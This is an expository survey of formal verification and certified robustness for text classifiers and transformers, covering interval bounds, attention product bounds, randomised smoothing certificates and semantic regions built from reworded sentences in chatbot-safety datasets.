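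Jia and colleagues trained networks to keep these bounds tight, then attacked the networks by searching for harmful substitutions. On IMDB, accuracy under attack was 75%, compared with 8% for normal training and 35% for training on randomly altered copies. On SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the corresponding figures were 75%, 41% and 71%. Random copies probably helped more on SNLI because the attacker could change only one of the two sentences, which leaves fewer combinations. These figures are upper limits on true robustness, since the search can miss a harmful combination.

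Their largest networks had on the order of 100,000 parameters. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried interval bounds on BERT, a transformer with about a thousand times as many parameters, and got no certificates, because the intervals widen exponentially with depth.

### A limited number of changes

An attacker who replaces every word is rather extreme. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, published in the same month, allow at most $\delta$ substitutions, of either words or characters. In the 10-word example, where each word has four alternatives besides itself, this gives far fewer sentences:

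| Changes allowed | Sentences covered |
|---|---|
| up to 1 | 41 |
| up to 2 | 761 |
| up to 3 | 8,441 |
| up to 10 | 9,765,625 |

Boxes cannot take advantage of this limit. Each word's box has to include all its substitutes, and nothing in the boxes prevents every word from changing at once. Huang and colleagues use a different shape, a simplex, whose corners come from the sentences with a single change. If $x_0$ is the original sentence's vector and $p_m$ is the vector of the $m$-th sentence with one change, the corners are $x_0$ itself and

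$$z_m = x_0 + \delta\,(p_m - x_0)$$

Setting $\delta = 3$ stretches each single change to three times its size. A sentence with three changed words is then the average of three corners, because the changes affect separate parts of the vector and averaging divides each one by three. With fewer changes, $x_0$ fills the remaining places in the average. The 41 corners therefore enclose all 8,441 sentences. To bound the first layer, the verifier runs each corner through it and records each unit's lowest and highest values. It then uses ordinary intervals for the later layers.

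Huang and colleagues tested shallow convolutional networks on AG News, which sorts news articles into four topics, and on SST, which contains sentences from film reviews labelled by sentiment. They trained the networks to withstand up to three changes and tested them with one to six. One of their example sentences, "you 've seen them a million times .", has 2,951 versions with up to three typos involving neighbouring keys. The network can be run on every version, so the bounds can be compared with the exact answer. For short inputs like this, the simplex is most useful during training, when the bound has to be recomputed constantly and takes only about as much computation as two runs of the network. Training this way greatly improved verified accuracy with little loss of ordinary accuracy.

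Another way to handle many sentences is to share work between them. Casadio and colleagues describe ARC, a 2021 method for LSTMs, which are networks that process a sentence from left to right and update an internal state at each word. Altered sentences that begin with the same words have the same state up to that point, so ARC computes that state once and reuses it.

### Deleting words

Welbl and colleagues (2020) also used interval bounds, but to prove a different property. According to Casadio and colleagues, their specification requires that a model must not become more confident when any subset of the input words is deleted. If $x_{-D}$ is the sentence without the words at positions $D$, and $P_c$ is the probability that the model gives to its original answer $c$, the property is

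$$P_c(x_{-D}) \le P_c(x) \quad \text{for every } D$$

A 10-word sentence has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ subsets of words. The concern is that a model may rely too little on its input and still give an answer with high confidence after the words that justified it are removed.

Neither this property nor robustness implies the other. Suppose a classifier is 90% sure that "Are you a robot?" asks about its identity. If its confidence falls to 40% after a deletion, the property holds even though the predicted class has changed. If its confidence rises to 95%, the class stays the same but the property fails. Confidence may also stay level, so a network that ignores its input passes this check too. Welbl and colleagues worked with attention-based models of roughly 100,000 parameters on SNLI and MNLI, a similar dataset.

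### Why attention is hard to bound

In a transformer, each attention head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for every word. The score between two words is the dot product of one word's query and the other's key, scaled by a constant. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values.

An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, but in the dot product of a query and a key, both factors vary with the network's input. The graph of each product $qk$ is a saddle, which curves upward in one direction and downward in another. Splitting a ReLU into cases makes it linear in each case, but this doesn't work for $qk$. With 20 words and 64 coordinates per vector, computing the scores of a single head takes 25,600 of these products.

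Shi and colleagues (2020) enclosed each product between two planes, a method that Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, take as their starting point. Suppose $q$ lies between $l_q$ and $u_q$, and $k$ between $l_k$ and $u_k$. Then $(q - l_q)(u_k - k)$ cannot be negative, since neither factor is, and multiplying it out gives an upper bound on $qk$. The product $(q - l_q)(k - l_k)$ gives a lower bound in the same way:

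$$l_k q + l_q k - l_q l_k \;\le\; qk \;\le\; u_k q + l_q k - l_q u_k$$

Both bounds are linear in $q$ and $k$, so the verifier can substitute them backward through the network as it does with the lines that bound a ReLU. Softmax needs similar linear bounds for its exponentials and its division, and one more product to combine them.

The choice of planes is not unique. Starting from the upper limit of $q$ instead of the lower one gives a second pair, which Liu and colleagues call the dual:

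$$u_k q + u_q k - u_q u_k \;\le\; qk \;\le\; l_k q + u_q k - u_q l_k$$

If $q$ and $k$ both run from −1 to 1, the two upper planes are $1 + q - k$ and $1 - q + k$. At $q = 1$, $k = -1$, the true product is −1. The first plane gives 3 and the second gives −1. At the opposite corner, $q = -1$ and $k = 1$, the product is again −1, but the first plane gives −1 and the second gives 3.

Using the lower of the two planes at every point would be best, but the minimum of two planes is no longer linear. Keeping both would make the number of planes grow exponentially through the layers. Liu and colleagues' method, BuFFeT, uses the fact that the minimum can be written with a ReLU. If the planes are $a$ and $b$, then

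$$\min(a,b) = a - \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) \;\le\; (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\, b \quad \text{for any } \alpha \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

The inequality uses the same adjustable lower line as α-CROWN. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives Shi and colleagues' plane, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the dual.

As with ordinary ReLUs, the best slope depends on the rest of the network. In the example, the bound is $1 + (1 - 2\alpha)(q - k)$. Suppose verifying the later layers requires an upper limit on $qk + q - k$, whose true maximum is 1. With $\alpha = 0$ the limit is 5, with $\alpha = 0.5$ it is 3, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is exactly 1. For $qk - q + k$ the order is reversed.

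BuFFeT comes in two versions. One picks 0 or 1 by comparing areas, and the other adjusts every $\alpha$ by gradient steps. Liu and colleagues tested both on ten sentiment classifiers. Eight were transformers with one, two, three or six layers, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact four-layer model. Each model had 140 tasks, 1,400 in all. They measured the largest $\epsilon$ that each method could verify.

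With one layer, BuFFeT did little or no better than Shi and colleagues' method. With six layers, the area rule verified an $\epsilon$ up to 1.8 times as large, and the adjusted version verified one up to 3.6 times as large. On TinyBERT, the largest improvement was about 2.7 times. The adjusted version took 33.5 to 96.9 times as long. For the six-layer model trained on SST, the average time rose from 11 seconds to 16 minutes.

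The ratios of 3.6 and 2.7 are the best individual cases. In a smaller comparison on a three-layer model with $\epsilon$ fixed, the adjusted version raised the guaranteed margin by only 0.46% on average. A tighter bound on softmax, published by Wei and colleagues in 2023, raised it by 1.18%. The two together raised it by 1.61%, so most of the improvement in that model came from the softmax bound.

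### What a ball around one word covers

Each of the 1,400 tasks varies one word's vector and keeps the others fixed. The region is an $\ell_1$ ball around the original vector, and the proof covers any substitute word whose vector lies inside it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such a ball may contain few meaningful words.

For text, checking every possible change is a simpler way to get this guarantee. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a ten-word sentence has fewer than 100,000 one-word changes. Running the network on all of them gives an exact answer and is practical for models of this size. A proof over a region has a clear advantage only if several words can change together, or if the input is continuous, as with sound. BuFFeT's bounds also apply to those cases, but the experiments do not test them.

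Bonaert and colleagues (2021) developed DeepT, which instead carries zonotopes through a transformer. Ordinary zonotopes limit each of their weights separately, which suits boxes. DeepT's "multi-norm" zonotopes can also limit a group of weights jointly, so they can describe an $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ ball exactly. Casadio and colleagues report that DeepT certified larger regions than Shi and colleagues' method and handled much larger networks. They also note that DeepT was meant to protect against synonym replacement, but its regions were defined by distance rather than by actual synonyms.

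### When the worst case can be computed exactly

None of these methods shows how far its bounds are from the true values. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) studies this problem for a single attention head. Ataei proves that the hardness comes from the product of query and key, not from softmax, which is often seen as the main obstacle. If the word vectors can vary within boxes, finding the worst case is NP-hard even with two words.

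With a list of substitutes, the problem becomes easy. Suppose we want to know how large the head's output can get in some direction. Let $s_j$ be the score of word $j$ and $h_j$ its value in that direction. The output is a weighted average, and it exceeds a threshold $t$ exactly when

$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j - t) > 0$$

Once the query is fixed, each term depends on only one word, so the worst substitute can be chosen for each word separately. In a sentence of 10 words with 5 choices each, the query comes from one word, so it has 5 versions. Each version requires one term for that word and 45 for the other nine, so 230 terms are enough to check whether the maximum exceeds a given threshold. Repeating this check for different thresholds finds the exact maximum over all 9.8 million sentences.

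This works only where the vectors for different words vary independently. After the first layer of a transformer, every vector depends on all the words, so there is no longer a separate list for each position.

For continuous regions, Ataei uses conic programming, a generalisation of linear programming that can closely represent the exponentials in softmax. The error of the resulting bound shrinks with the square of the region's radius. Halving the radius therefore cuts the error to about a quarter but only halves the output's actual range, so the bound becomes relatively more accurate as the region shrinks. Methods that bound one operation at a time add up the worst case of each, even if no single input produces all of them. The resulting looseness is the counterpart in attention of the barrier for methods that enclose each ReLU separately.

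On all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the conic bound was tighter than the CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Each certificate covers one head's output in one direction, for small changes to the head's input vectors. A proof about the whole model would also have to account for how those changes propagate through its twelve layers.

### Voting over altered copies

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network altogether. It builds a new classifier that makes many randomly altered copies of the input, runs the original network $f$ on each, and returns the most common answer. In a common version for text called RanMASK, each copy keeps $s$ of the $n$ words, chosen at random, and replaces the rest with a mask symbol. If $M(x,H)$ is the copy that keeps the positions in $H$, the smoothed classifier is

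$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P_H\big(f(M(x,H)) = c\big)$$

Suppose an attacker changes $d$ words. Any copy that hides all of the changed words is identical to the copy made from the original sentence, so $f$ gives it the same answer. Only copies that show at least one changed word can vote differently. Their share is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{s} \Big/ \binom{n}{s}$$

The probability of each class can therefore shift by at most $\Delta$. With two classes, the prediction cannot change if the predicted class has a probability above $0.5 + \Delta$. With more classes, it cannot change if the predicted class leads every other class by more than $2\Delta$.

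Suppose a sentence has 20 words and each copy shows only two of them. If one word is changed, 10% of the copies show it. If three are changed, 28% of the copies show at least one of them, and if four are changed, 37% do. The exact probability that the model classifies a copy as "positive" is unknown, so the method estimates it from a sample. If the model classifies 880 of 1,000 copies as "positive", then with 95% confidence the true probability is at least about 0.86. Changing three words could lower this bound by 0.28 to 0.58, which is still a majority, but changing four could lower it by 0.37 to 0.49. The certified number of changed words, usually called the certified radius, is therefore three.

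Unlike a list of synonyms, this covers replacing any three words with any other words. With a vocabulary of 10,000, that is more than $10^{15}$ sentences, including ones where "good" becomes "bad". A badly misspelled word counts as one change. Inserted or deleted words fall outside the set, because the argument relies on comparing sentences of the same length position by position.

The guarantee comes with two conditions that the earlier methods don't have. First, there is a small chance that the sample was misleading and the certificate is false. The smoothing studies that Casadio and colleagues list allowed an error rate between 0.1% and 5% and, where they give a number, used 5,000 to 30,050 copies per input. Second, the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, and the original network may still fail on the same sentence. To benefit from the guarantee, an operator has to run the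 vote on every message, which can multiply the computation by a hundred or more.

In return, the method doesn't depend on the network's internals, so it can be applied to models that verifiers can't handle. The main difficulty is that $f$ has to classify text with masked words. SAFER, a method from 2020, replaces words with random synonyms instead of masks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that SAFER gained some robustness, but its ordinary accuracy fell from 96% to 82%.

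### Smoothing for large language models

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied smoothing to ChatGPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model they could only query. Their method, *CluCERT*, first uses a language model to rank the words by importance and drops the least important. It then makes copies with random synonym replacements, groups the copies by meaning, and keeps only the largest group for the vote. The tests used 2,000 examples from each dataset, with 1,000 copies per input and 95% confidence. One dataset, GSM8K, contains school mathematics problems, a new kind of task for such certificates.

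| Average certified radius (words) | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

SST-2 is the two-class version of SST. SelfDenoise is a variant of RanMASK in which a language model fills in the masked words before the vote. CluCERT was also about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise, because it looks up synonyms in a dictionary instead of generating them with a language model.

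However, the proof behind these figures has gaps. It requires a copy of the altered text that hides the changed words to be identical to a copy of the original. But a synonym for a hidden word depends on that word, so if the attacker changes "good" to "awful", the synonyms change too and the copies may differ.

The method also multiplies $\Delta$ by a correction factor, which should reflect how often the winning class wins when a changed word is visible. Wang, Jin and colleagues set it to the class's overall probability of winning, assuming the two are independent. But an attacker would choose the words that matter most, and the class probably wins more often than average when those words are visible. If so, the factor is too small, which makes the certified radius too large. The radius also counts changes to the shortened text, and changing a word in the full text could affect which words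 the shortened text keeps. For these reasons, CluCERT's numbers are better read as estimates of robustness than as proofs.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertMoE*, tested whether smoothing certificates hold in practice for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each word to a few of many smaller networks called experts. They ran standard attacks on each certified input, staying within the certified number of changes. On SST-2, the attacks broke more than 30% of the certificates. One certificate failed when "is this progress?" became "is this breakthrough?".

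Their explanation is that a changed word can alter the routing, so that a different set of experts handles the input and the certificate no longer describes the same function. CertMoE therefore certifies two things. It first checks that the router's choices stay within a limited pool of experts, and then that the vote is stable when only that pool is available. The certified radius is the smaller of the two, and the computation takes about twice as long. The results with RanMASK as the base method on SST-2 were:

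| Model | Certified, RanMASK | Broken | Certified, CertMoE | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 94% | 33% | 64% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 89% | 39% | 44% | 9% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 94% | 36% | 38% | 0% |

"Certified" is the share of 100 test inputs that received a certificate, and "broken" is the share of those certificates that an attack violated. The intended confidence was 90%.

The finding that so many certificates fail is important, but routing is probably not the main cause of the failures. The smoothing argument doesn't depend on how $f$ works inside. A mixture-of-experts model still maps each text to an answer, and identical copies still get identical votes. The study included no ordinary model for comparison, so it can't show that routing makes failures more common.

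A more likely cause is that every method in the study masked only 20% of the words. In a 20-word sentence, a single changed word is visible in 80% of the copies. Only the other 20% are sure to vote as before, which is far short of a majority, so the argument cannot certify even one changed word. These methods produce certificates only because, like CluCERT, they multiply $\Delta$ by an estimated correction factor, and the estimate must have been too low.

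CertMoE has the same weakness. On Qwen1.5-MoE, attacks broke 6% of the certificates with a pool of 12 of the 60 experts, as shown in the table, but 45% with a pool of 24, which is more than for RanMASK alone. A valid certificate would hold for any pool size. Wang, Gao and colleagues choose the size using separate validation data, which makes CertMoE useful for filtering out unreliable certificates, but the certificates it keeps are still not proofs.

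## How the region to be verified is built from sentences

A classifier that takes whole-sentence embeddings has no table of word vectors to build a region from, so the region has to come from example sentences. Casadio and colleagues start from one sentence, generate misspelled and reworded versions of it, embed them all and enclose the points in a box. *ANTONIO* (Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2023) describes the software that carries out these steps and was later used to produce the safeNLP problems.

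### Rewording the sentence

The changes come at three levels. Character-level changes imitate typing mistakes:

| Change | "Are you a robot?" becomes |
|---|---|
| Insert a character | Are yovu a robot? |
| Delete a character | Are you a robt? |
| Replace a character with a neighbouring key | Are you a ronot? |
| Swap two adjacent characters | Are you a rboot? |
| Repeat a character | Arre you a robot? |

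The software picks a random word of at least three letters and never alters its first or last letter. It doesn't change upper case to lower case, because case doesn't affect the embedding.

Word-level changes delete or repeat a word, reorder neighbouring words, change a verb's tense or number, or add a negation. Reordering can turn "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" into "Can u tell me if you are chatbot a?", and a change of tense can turn it into "Can u tell me if you were a chatbot?" Negation is harmless here, since "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" still calls for disclosure. In the second main case that Casadio and colleagues study, a chatbot must recognise medical questions to avoid giving medical advice. The dataset for that case has 2,917 queries, of which 1,417 are medical. Negation is riskier there, since it would turn "pain when straightening knee" into "no pain when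 straightening knee", so they don't use it.

Two language models reword whole sentences. Polyjuice is a version of GPT-2 trained further on pairs of related sentences. Vicuna, an open chatbot, rephrases each sentence five times. For example, it can turn "How long will I be contagious?" into "Will I be contagious for long?" These versions are more varied than those made by adding typos, but some change the meaning.

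### From points to a box

The Sentence-BERT model in ANTONIO turns each sentence into 384 numbers. ANTONIO then rotates the data and applies principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. This leaves 30 numbers as input to the classifiers in these experiments. Fewer inputs make verification easier, but two sentences whose embeddings differ only in the discarded directions end up at the same point. From here on, $E$ includes the rotation and reduction.

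Put the vectors of $q$ sentences into a matrix $X$ with one row per sentence and one column per coordinate. The smallest box that contains them all is

$$\mathbb{H}(X) = \{x \in \mathbb{R}^m : \min_i X_{ij} \le x_j \le \max_i X_{ij} \text{ for every } j\}$$

A geometric subspace uses no rewordings. The standard example is the epsilon-cube around one embedded sentence $E(s)$. This cube is the smallest box containing the opposite corners $E(s) - \epsilon(1,\dots,1)$ and $E(s) + \epsilon(1,\dots,1)$, so it is a special case of the formula for $\mathbb{H}$.

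A semantic subspace takes its limits from rewordings. If $A_t^b(s)$ is a set of $b$ rewordings of $s$ of type $t$, the region is

$$\mathbb{H}\big(E(\{s\} \cup A_t^b(s))\big)$$

where $E$ applies to each sentence in turn. For "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" and six word-level changes, this is the smallest box around seven points. Doing the same for every positive sentence in R-U-A-Robot gives 3,400 boxes. In later experiments, Casadio and colleagues combine 16 rewordings per sentence: five at the character level, six at the word level and five from Vicuna.

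An epsilon-cube is equally wide in every coordinate, whereas a semantic box is wider in the coordinates where the rewordings move the vector more.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose three versions of the same question have embeddings at $(0,0)$, $(1,1.1)$ and $(2,2)$, and a sentence of another class is at $(1.8,0.3)$. The smallest axis-aligned box around the three versions runs from 0 to 2 in both coordinates, so it also contains the sentence from the other class. A sound verifier can therefore prove that the network assigns the whole box to the question's class only if the network misclassifies that sentence.

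An epsilon-cube centred on $(1,1.1)$ does no better. It needs $\epsilon = 1.1$ to include the other two versions, which gives it an area of 4.84 and again includes the wrong-class sentence. Excluding that sentence requires $\epsilon$ below 0.8, but the cube then contains neither of the other versions.

The three points lie almost on a diagonal, so it helps to turn the axes by 45 degrees. The new coordinates are

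$$u = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{x_2 - x_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The three versions are now at about $(0,0)$, $(1.48,0.07)$ and $(2.83,0)$. Their box is 2.83 long and 0.07 wide, with an area of 0.2. The wrong-class sentence is at $(1.48,-1.06)$, well outside it.

### Convex hulls and zonotopes

The tightest convex region around a set of points is their convex hull, which contains every weighted average of them:

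$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{q} \lambda_i E(s_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{q} \lambda_i = 1$$

In the example it is a triangle with an area of 0.1. Casadio and colleagues compare the hull with two simpler shapes:

| Shape | Smallest area in the example | Order of construction cost | Support as an input region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | 0.1 | $q^{m/2}$ for $q$ points | rare |
| Zonotope | 0.2 | $m \cdot p$ for $p$ directions | few tools, including CORA |
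| Upright box | 4 | $m$ | all tools |

They rule out the hull because it would take too much computation. For the 3,400 positive sentences in 30 dimensions, $q^{m/2}$ is about $10^{53}$. But this is the computation needed to list the hull's faces, and a verifier doesn't need that list. It can treat the weights $\lambda_i$ as the inputs and compute $x$ from them. The weights have to satisfy one linear condition, which suits methods based on linear constraints. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses the related fact that a zonotope with constraints on its weights can represent any convex polytope, including the hull of a finite set of points.

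The hull of one sentence's rewordings is too small, which is a better reason to avoid it. A sentence and its 16 rewordings make 17 points, which span at most 16 dimensions. In a 30-dimensional space their hull has no volume, just as a triangle has no volume in a room. A new rewording would almost never fall inside it, so the proof would cover almost no sentences beyond the original 17. Casadio and colleagues find a similar problem with methods that approximate a hull from the inside, whose regions contain almost no sentences. The box is looser, but it normally has some width in every coordinate, so new sentences can fall inside.

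Zonotopes come between the two. They can tilt, but they are always symmetric about their centre, so they can't fit a lopsided cluster exactly. The tilted box in the example is a zonotope with two directions:

$$x_1 = 0.975 + \lambda_1 - 0.025\lambda_2, \qquad x_2 = 1.025 + \lambda_1 + 0.025\lambda_2$$

Here $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ each range from −1 to 1. Because these equations have the form of a linear layer, one can place them in front of the network and verify the longer network on the upright square of $\lambda$ values. The resulting proof covers exactly the tilted region, and any verifier that handles boxes can produce it, even if it doesn't support tilted regions directly.

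The standard query language can also describe the tilted box directly. In the grammar that Roy and colleagues define for VNN-LIB 2.0, the conditions are:

```
(assert (>= (+ X[0] X[1]) 0.0))
(assert (<= (+ X[0] X[1]) 4.0))
(assert (>= (- X[1] X[0]) 0.0))
(assert (<= (- X[1] X[0]) 0.1))
```

The wrong-class sentence fails the third condition because $0.3 - 1.8$ is negative. Sources disagree on whether the previous version of the language, 1.0, allowed such arithmetic. Roy and colleagues write that it had the same arithmetic operations, while Ladner and colleagues write that it lacked linear arithmetic constraints. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, and tools accepted different variants of it, so both accounts may describe how it was actually used.

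The verifier CORA is built on zonotopes and accepts them as input regions, and *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* uses it this way. When Casadio and colleagues ran CORA on their best medical classifier, it verified 56% of the regions when they were zonotopes and 29% when they were rotated boxes. α,β-CROWN verified 88% of the rotated boxes, so on this problem using a stronger verifier helped more than using a tighter shape.

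### Shrinking

If a box contains a known sentence of the wrong class, moving one of the box's sides can exclude it. For each such sentence, the shrinking algorithm of Casadio and colleagues finds the nearer of the box's two limits in each coordinate. It counts how many right-class sentences the box would lose if that limit moved just past the unwanted sentence, then makes the move that loses the fewest.

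In the two-dimensional example, the nearer limit in the first coordinate is 2, and moving it to just below 1.8 excludes the version at $(2,2)$. In the second coordinate, the nearer limit is 0, and moving it to just above 0.3 excludes the version at $(0,0)$. Either change removes one of the box's three sentences, although the area falls only from 4 to about 3.6 or 3.4, respectively.

The move is as small as possible, which keeps the algorithm fast but leaves the area around the unwanted sentence inside the box. For example, a misspelling of that sentence that lands at $(1.7,0.4)$ would still be in the box after either move. Casadio and colleagues point out that if the network classifies such a variant correctly, the box can never be verified. They expect this to matter most for large regions. The algorithm also removes only the wrong-class sentences in the dataset, so others can remain in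 the box.

### Clustering

Another remedy is to replace one large box with several small ones. Casadio and colleagues use k-means, which divides the points into $k$ groups by repeatedly assigning each point to the nearest of $k$ centres and moving each centre to the average of its group. With $k = 2$, the best division of the example puts $(0,0)$ in one group and the other two versions in the second. The first group's box is a single point, and the second group's box has an area of 0.9 and excludes the wrong-class sentence.

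The main drawback of clustering is that the boxes no longer cover the space between groups, and as $k$ grows they shrink towards individual sentences. Clustering also doesn't guarantee that every unwanted sentence is excluded, so Casadio and colleagues combine it with shrinking. They apply this method to all the positive sentences in a dataset, with 50 to 250 clusters, rather than to the rewordings of one sentence. They class the resulting boxes as geometric because no rewordings are involved, although the choice of points depends on the sentences' labels.

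### Rotation

The 45-degree turn in the example was chosen by eye. In 30 dimensions, Casadio and colleagues find the rotation by singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix of embeddings as

$$X = U \Sigma V^{\mathsf{T}}$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions, ordered by how far the points extend along them from the origin. Multiplying $X$ by $V$ makes these directions the new axes. This rotates the data and keeps the boxes aligned with the axes. The classifier takes the rotated coordinates as its input, so the verifier needs no special support for rotated boxes.

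For the three points in the example, the decomposition gives a rotation of 45.6 degrees and a box with an area of 0.24. The smallest possible area is 0.2, so the method comes close here but doesn't always find the tightest box.

The rotation can do much worse if the data are far from the origin. Casadio and colleagues describe the new axes as the directions of greatest variance, but this is guaranteed only if the average of the points is subtracted first. Their definition applies the decomposition directly to the embeddings. Suppose all the points in the example move 10 units to the right. The first direction now points mostly from the origin towards the group, and the axes turn by only 5.7 degrees. The box has an area of 3.9 and again contains the wrong-class sentence. Subtracting the average first brings the area back to about 0.2.

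ANTONIO also applies one rotation to the whole dataset before drawing any boxes, and a rotation that shrinks the boxes for most sentences can enlarge them for others. If a sentence and its rewording are at $(5,0)$ and $(7,0.1)$, the upright box around them has an area of 0.2. If the points are first rotated by 45 degrees, the area is about 2.

A separate rotation for each sentence would avoid this, and a linear layer in front of the network could implement it. But separate rotations would bring back the problem with the hull. The 17 points would have no width in at least 13 of the 30 new directions, so the box would be flat and new sentences would almost never fall inside. A shared rotation fits less tightly but usually leaves each box with some width in every direction.

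### Where meaning enters

A semantic subspace is a geometric object, and meaning affects only which points are used to build it. The box depends only on the smallest and largest values of those points in each coordinate, so the verifier receives 60 numbers for a 30-dimensional box, as it would for an epsilon-cube.

The box therefore contains many vectors that no rewording produced. In the two-dimensional example, the corner $(2,0)$ takes its first coordinate from one version of the question and its second from another. Boxes around word substitutes also contain such vectors, but the list of substitutes defines exactly which sentences the proof covers. The 16 rewordings are only a sample of the ways to ask the question, so others may fall outside the box.

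Adding a rewording to the sample can enlarge the box but never shrink it, and a single unusual one can enlarge it a lot. In the example, a fourth version at $(0.5,3)$ would increase the area of the upright box from 4 to 6. Because the rewordings are partly random, running the software twice on the same sentence can give two different regions. Semantic boxes also differ from epsilon-cubes in both size and shape, so a fair comparison between them has to account for volume.

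### Semantic regions for images

Meaningful changes to an image often have a parameter that can be bounded directly. Brightening a photograph adds the same number $\beta$ to every pixel, as long as no pixel reaches its maximum. The results form a straight line in the space of images, and a linear layer with $\beta$ as its only input describes them exactly. An epsilon-cube of the same width also contains images in which each pixel brightens or darkens independently.

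Rotating an image is harder, because pixel values don't change linearly with the angle. DeepG, a certification method from 2019 described in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020), takes a range of angles or other parameters and computes an outer region that contains every image the transformation can produce. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster and more precise successor from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, which covers rotation, scaling, shearing and translation.

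The outer region can still be loose. In the MetaRoom problems from the 2026 competition, which Ladner and colleagues describe, a camera in a room moves a tiny distance, such as a hundredth of a millimetre, or turns slightly. Only one number varies, but the specification gives separate lower and upper limits for all 5,376 pixel values. The resulting box includes images that no camera position would produce, much as a box around rewordings includes vectors that match no sentence. Because the camera's movement is a known parameter, one can divide its range into smaller intervals and draw a tighter box for each. This is not possible for rewordings, because no continuous series of sentences connects "Are you a robot?" to "Am I speaking with a person?"

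Some changes, such as different weather, have no simple formula. They can instead be described with a generative model, a network that turns a few numbers into an image. Placing this model in front of the classifier gives one longer network whose inputs are those numbers. One set of problems in the competition uses this method for sheared digits. Another connects a generator that draws a car at a given distance to a network that estimates the distance from the image. These combined networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs: the distance and four numbers that control the surroundings.

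*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) applied a generative model to rotated and shifted digits. The range of values for each pixel was about 40% narrower on average than with DeepG. However, a proof of this kind covers only the images the generator can produce. If the generator doesn't reproduce real rotations or real roads accurately, the proof may miss some images the classifier will receive in use.

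## Whether verified regions contain sentences people might write

A proof about a box applies to a sentence only if the sentence's embedding falls inside the box. In the paper on ANTONIO, Casadio and colleagues argue that an epsilon-ball small enough to verify is very unlikely to contain any new sentence. Proving the network robust on such a ball would give no more assurance than measuring the network's accuracy. Their later study, *NLP Verification*, tests this argument with a new measure called generalisability.

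### Generalisability

Generalisability is the percentage of a chosen set of embedded sentences that fall inside at least one region. If $V$ is the set of embeddings and $S_1, \dots, S_l$ are the regions, it is

$$\text{generalisability} = 100\% \times \frac{|V \cap (S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_l)|}{|V|}$$

Suppose there are ten new rewordings and two regions. If one region contains four of the rewordings, the other contains three, and one rewording is in both, generalisability is 60%.

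Computing this requires only the embeddings and the limits of the boxes, not the classifier or a verifier, so a region counts in full even if the network fails on it. A region that covered the whole space would score 100%. Verifiability has the opposite weakness, because a region consisting of a single correctly classified point always verifies. *AutoSpec* (2024), which generates specifications for other kinds of networks, scores them by precision and recall on a labelled dataset, which serves a similar purpose to using these two measures together.

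For cubes around fixed centres, changing $\epsilon$ cannot improve both measures. The smaller cube lies inside the larger one, so a network that is robust on the larger cube is also robust on the smaller one, and every sentence in the smaller cube is also in the larger one. As $\epsilon$ grows, the share of cubes on which the network is robust therefore cannot rise, and generalisability cannot fall. Casadio and colleagues call this the verifiability-generalisability trade-off. Experiments are needed only to measure its steepness. The argument doesn't apply to regions of different shapes when neither contains the other, so a better shape could improve both measures.

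### The two datasets

Gros, Li and Yu (2021) generated all the positive questions in *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset* from a grammar, which is a set of rules for combining interchangeable parts. In their toy example, two openings ("are you a" and "am i talking to a") combine with six nouns to give 12 questions. The real grammar has over 150 rules and can produce more than 100,000 questions. But after the first several thousand, most new questions are small edits of earlier ones, so many questions in the dataset are probably near-duplicates.

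Gros and colleagues also collected 370 new utterances from 31 crowd workers, requesting both creative ways to ask whether one is talking to a machine and difficult negative examples. The grammar has a very large set of rules, but it recognised only 48% of the positive examples.

People wrote all of the medical sentences. For *Risk-graded Safety for Handling Medical Queries in Conversational AI*, Abercrombie and Rieser (2022) took the medical queries from post titles on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum for medical questions, and the other sentences from post titles in randomly chosen parts of Reddit. They used titles because these, like messages to chatbots, tend to be short. They warn that titles and chatbot messages may still differ, since people might ask a chatbot more urgent first-aid questions. The medical queries cover many different complaints, whereas the positive robot questions are mostly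 versions of one question. Ladner and colleagues name both datasets as the basis of the safeNLP problems.

For each dataset, Casadio and colleagues trained a classifier the same size as those in safeNLP, without trying to make it robust. Over five training runs, the average accuracy on test sentences was 93.57% for robot questions and 94.49% for medical queries.

They then drew one region around each positive training sentence. They report 3,400 robot regions, but the total volumes they give imply 2,890, which is the number of positive and ambiguous questions in the training and validation parts of the dataset. There are 989 medical regions.

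### Small cubes and one large box

To measure generalisability, Casadio and colleagues altered the same positive sentences again. They used the typos and word-level edits described earlier, and for the medical queries they also used Polyjuice. This gave 144,500 rewordings of the robot sentences (about 50 per sentence) and 11,209 of the medical ones (about 11 per sentence).

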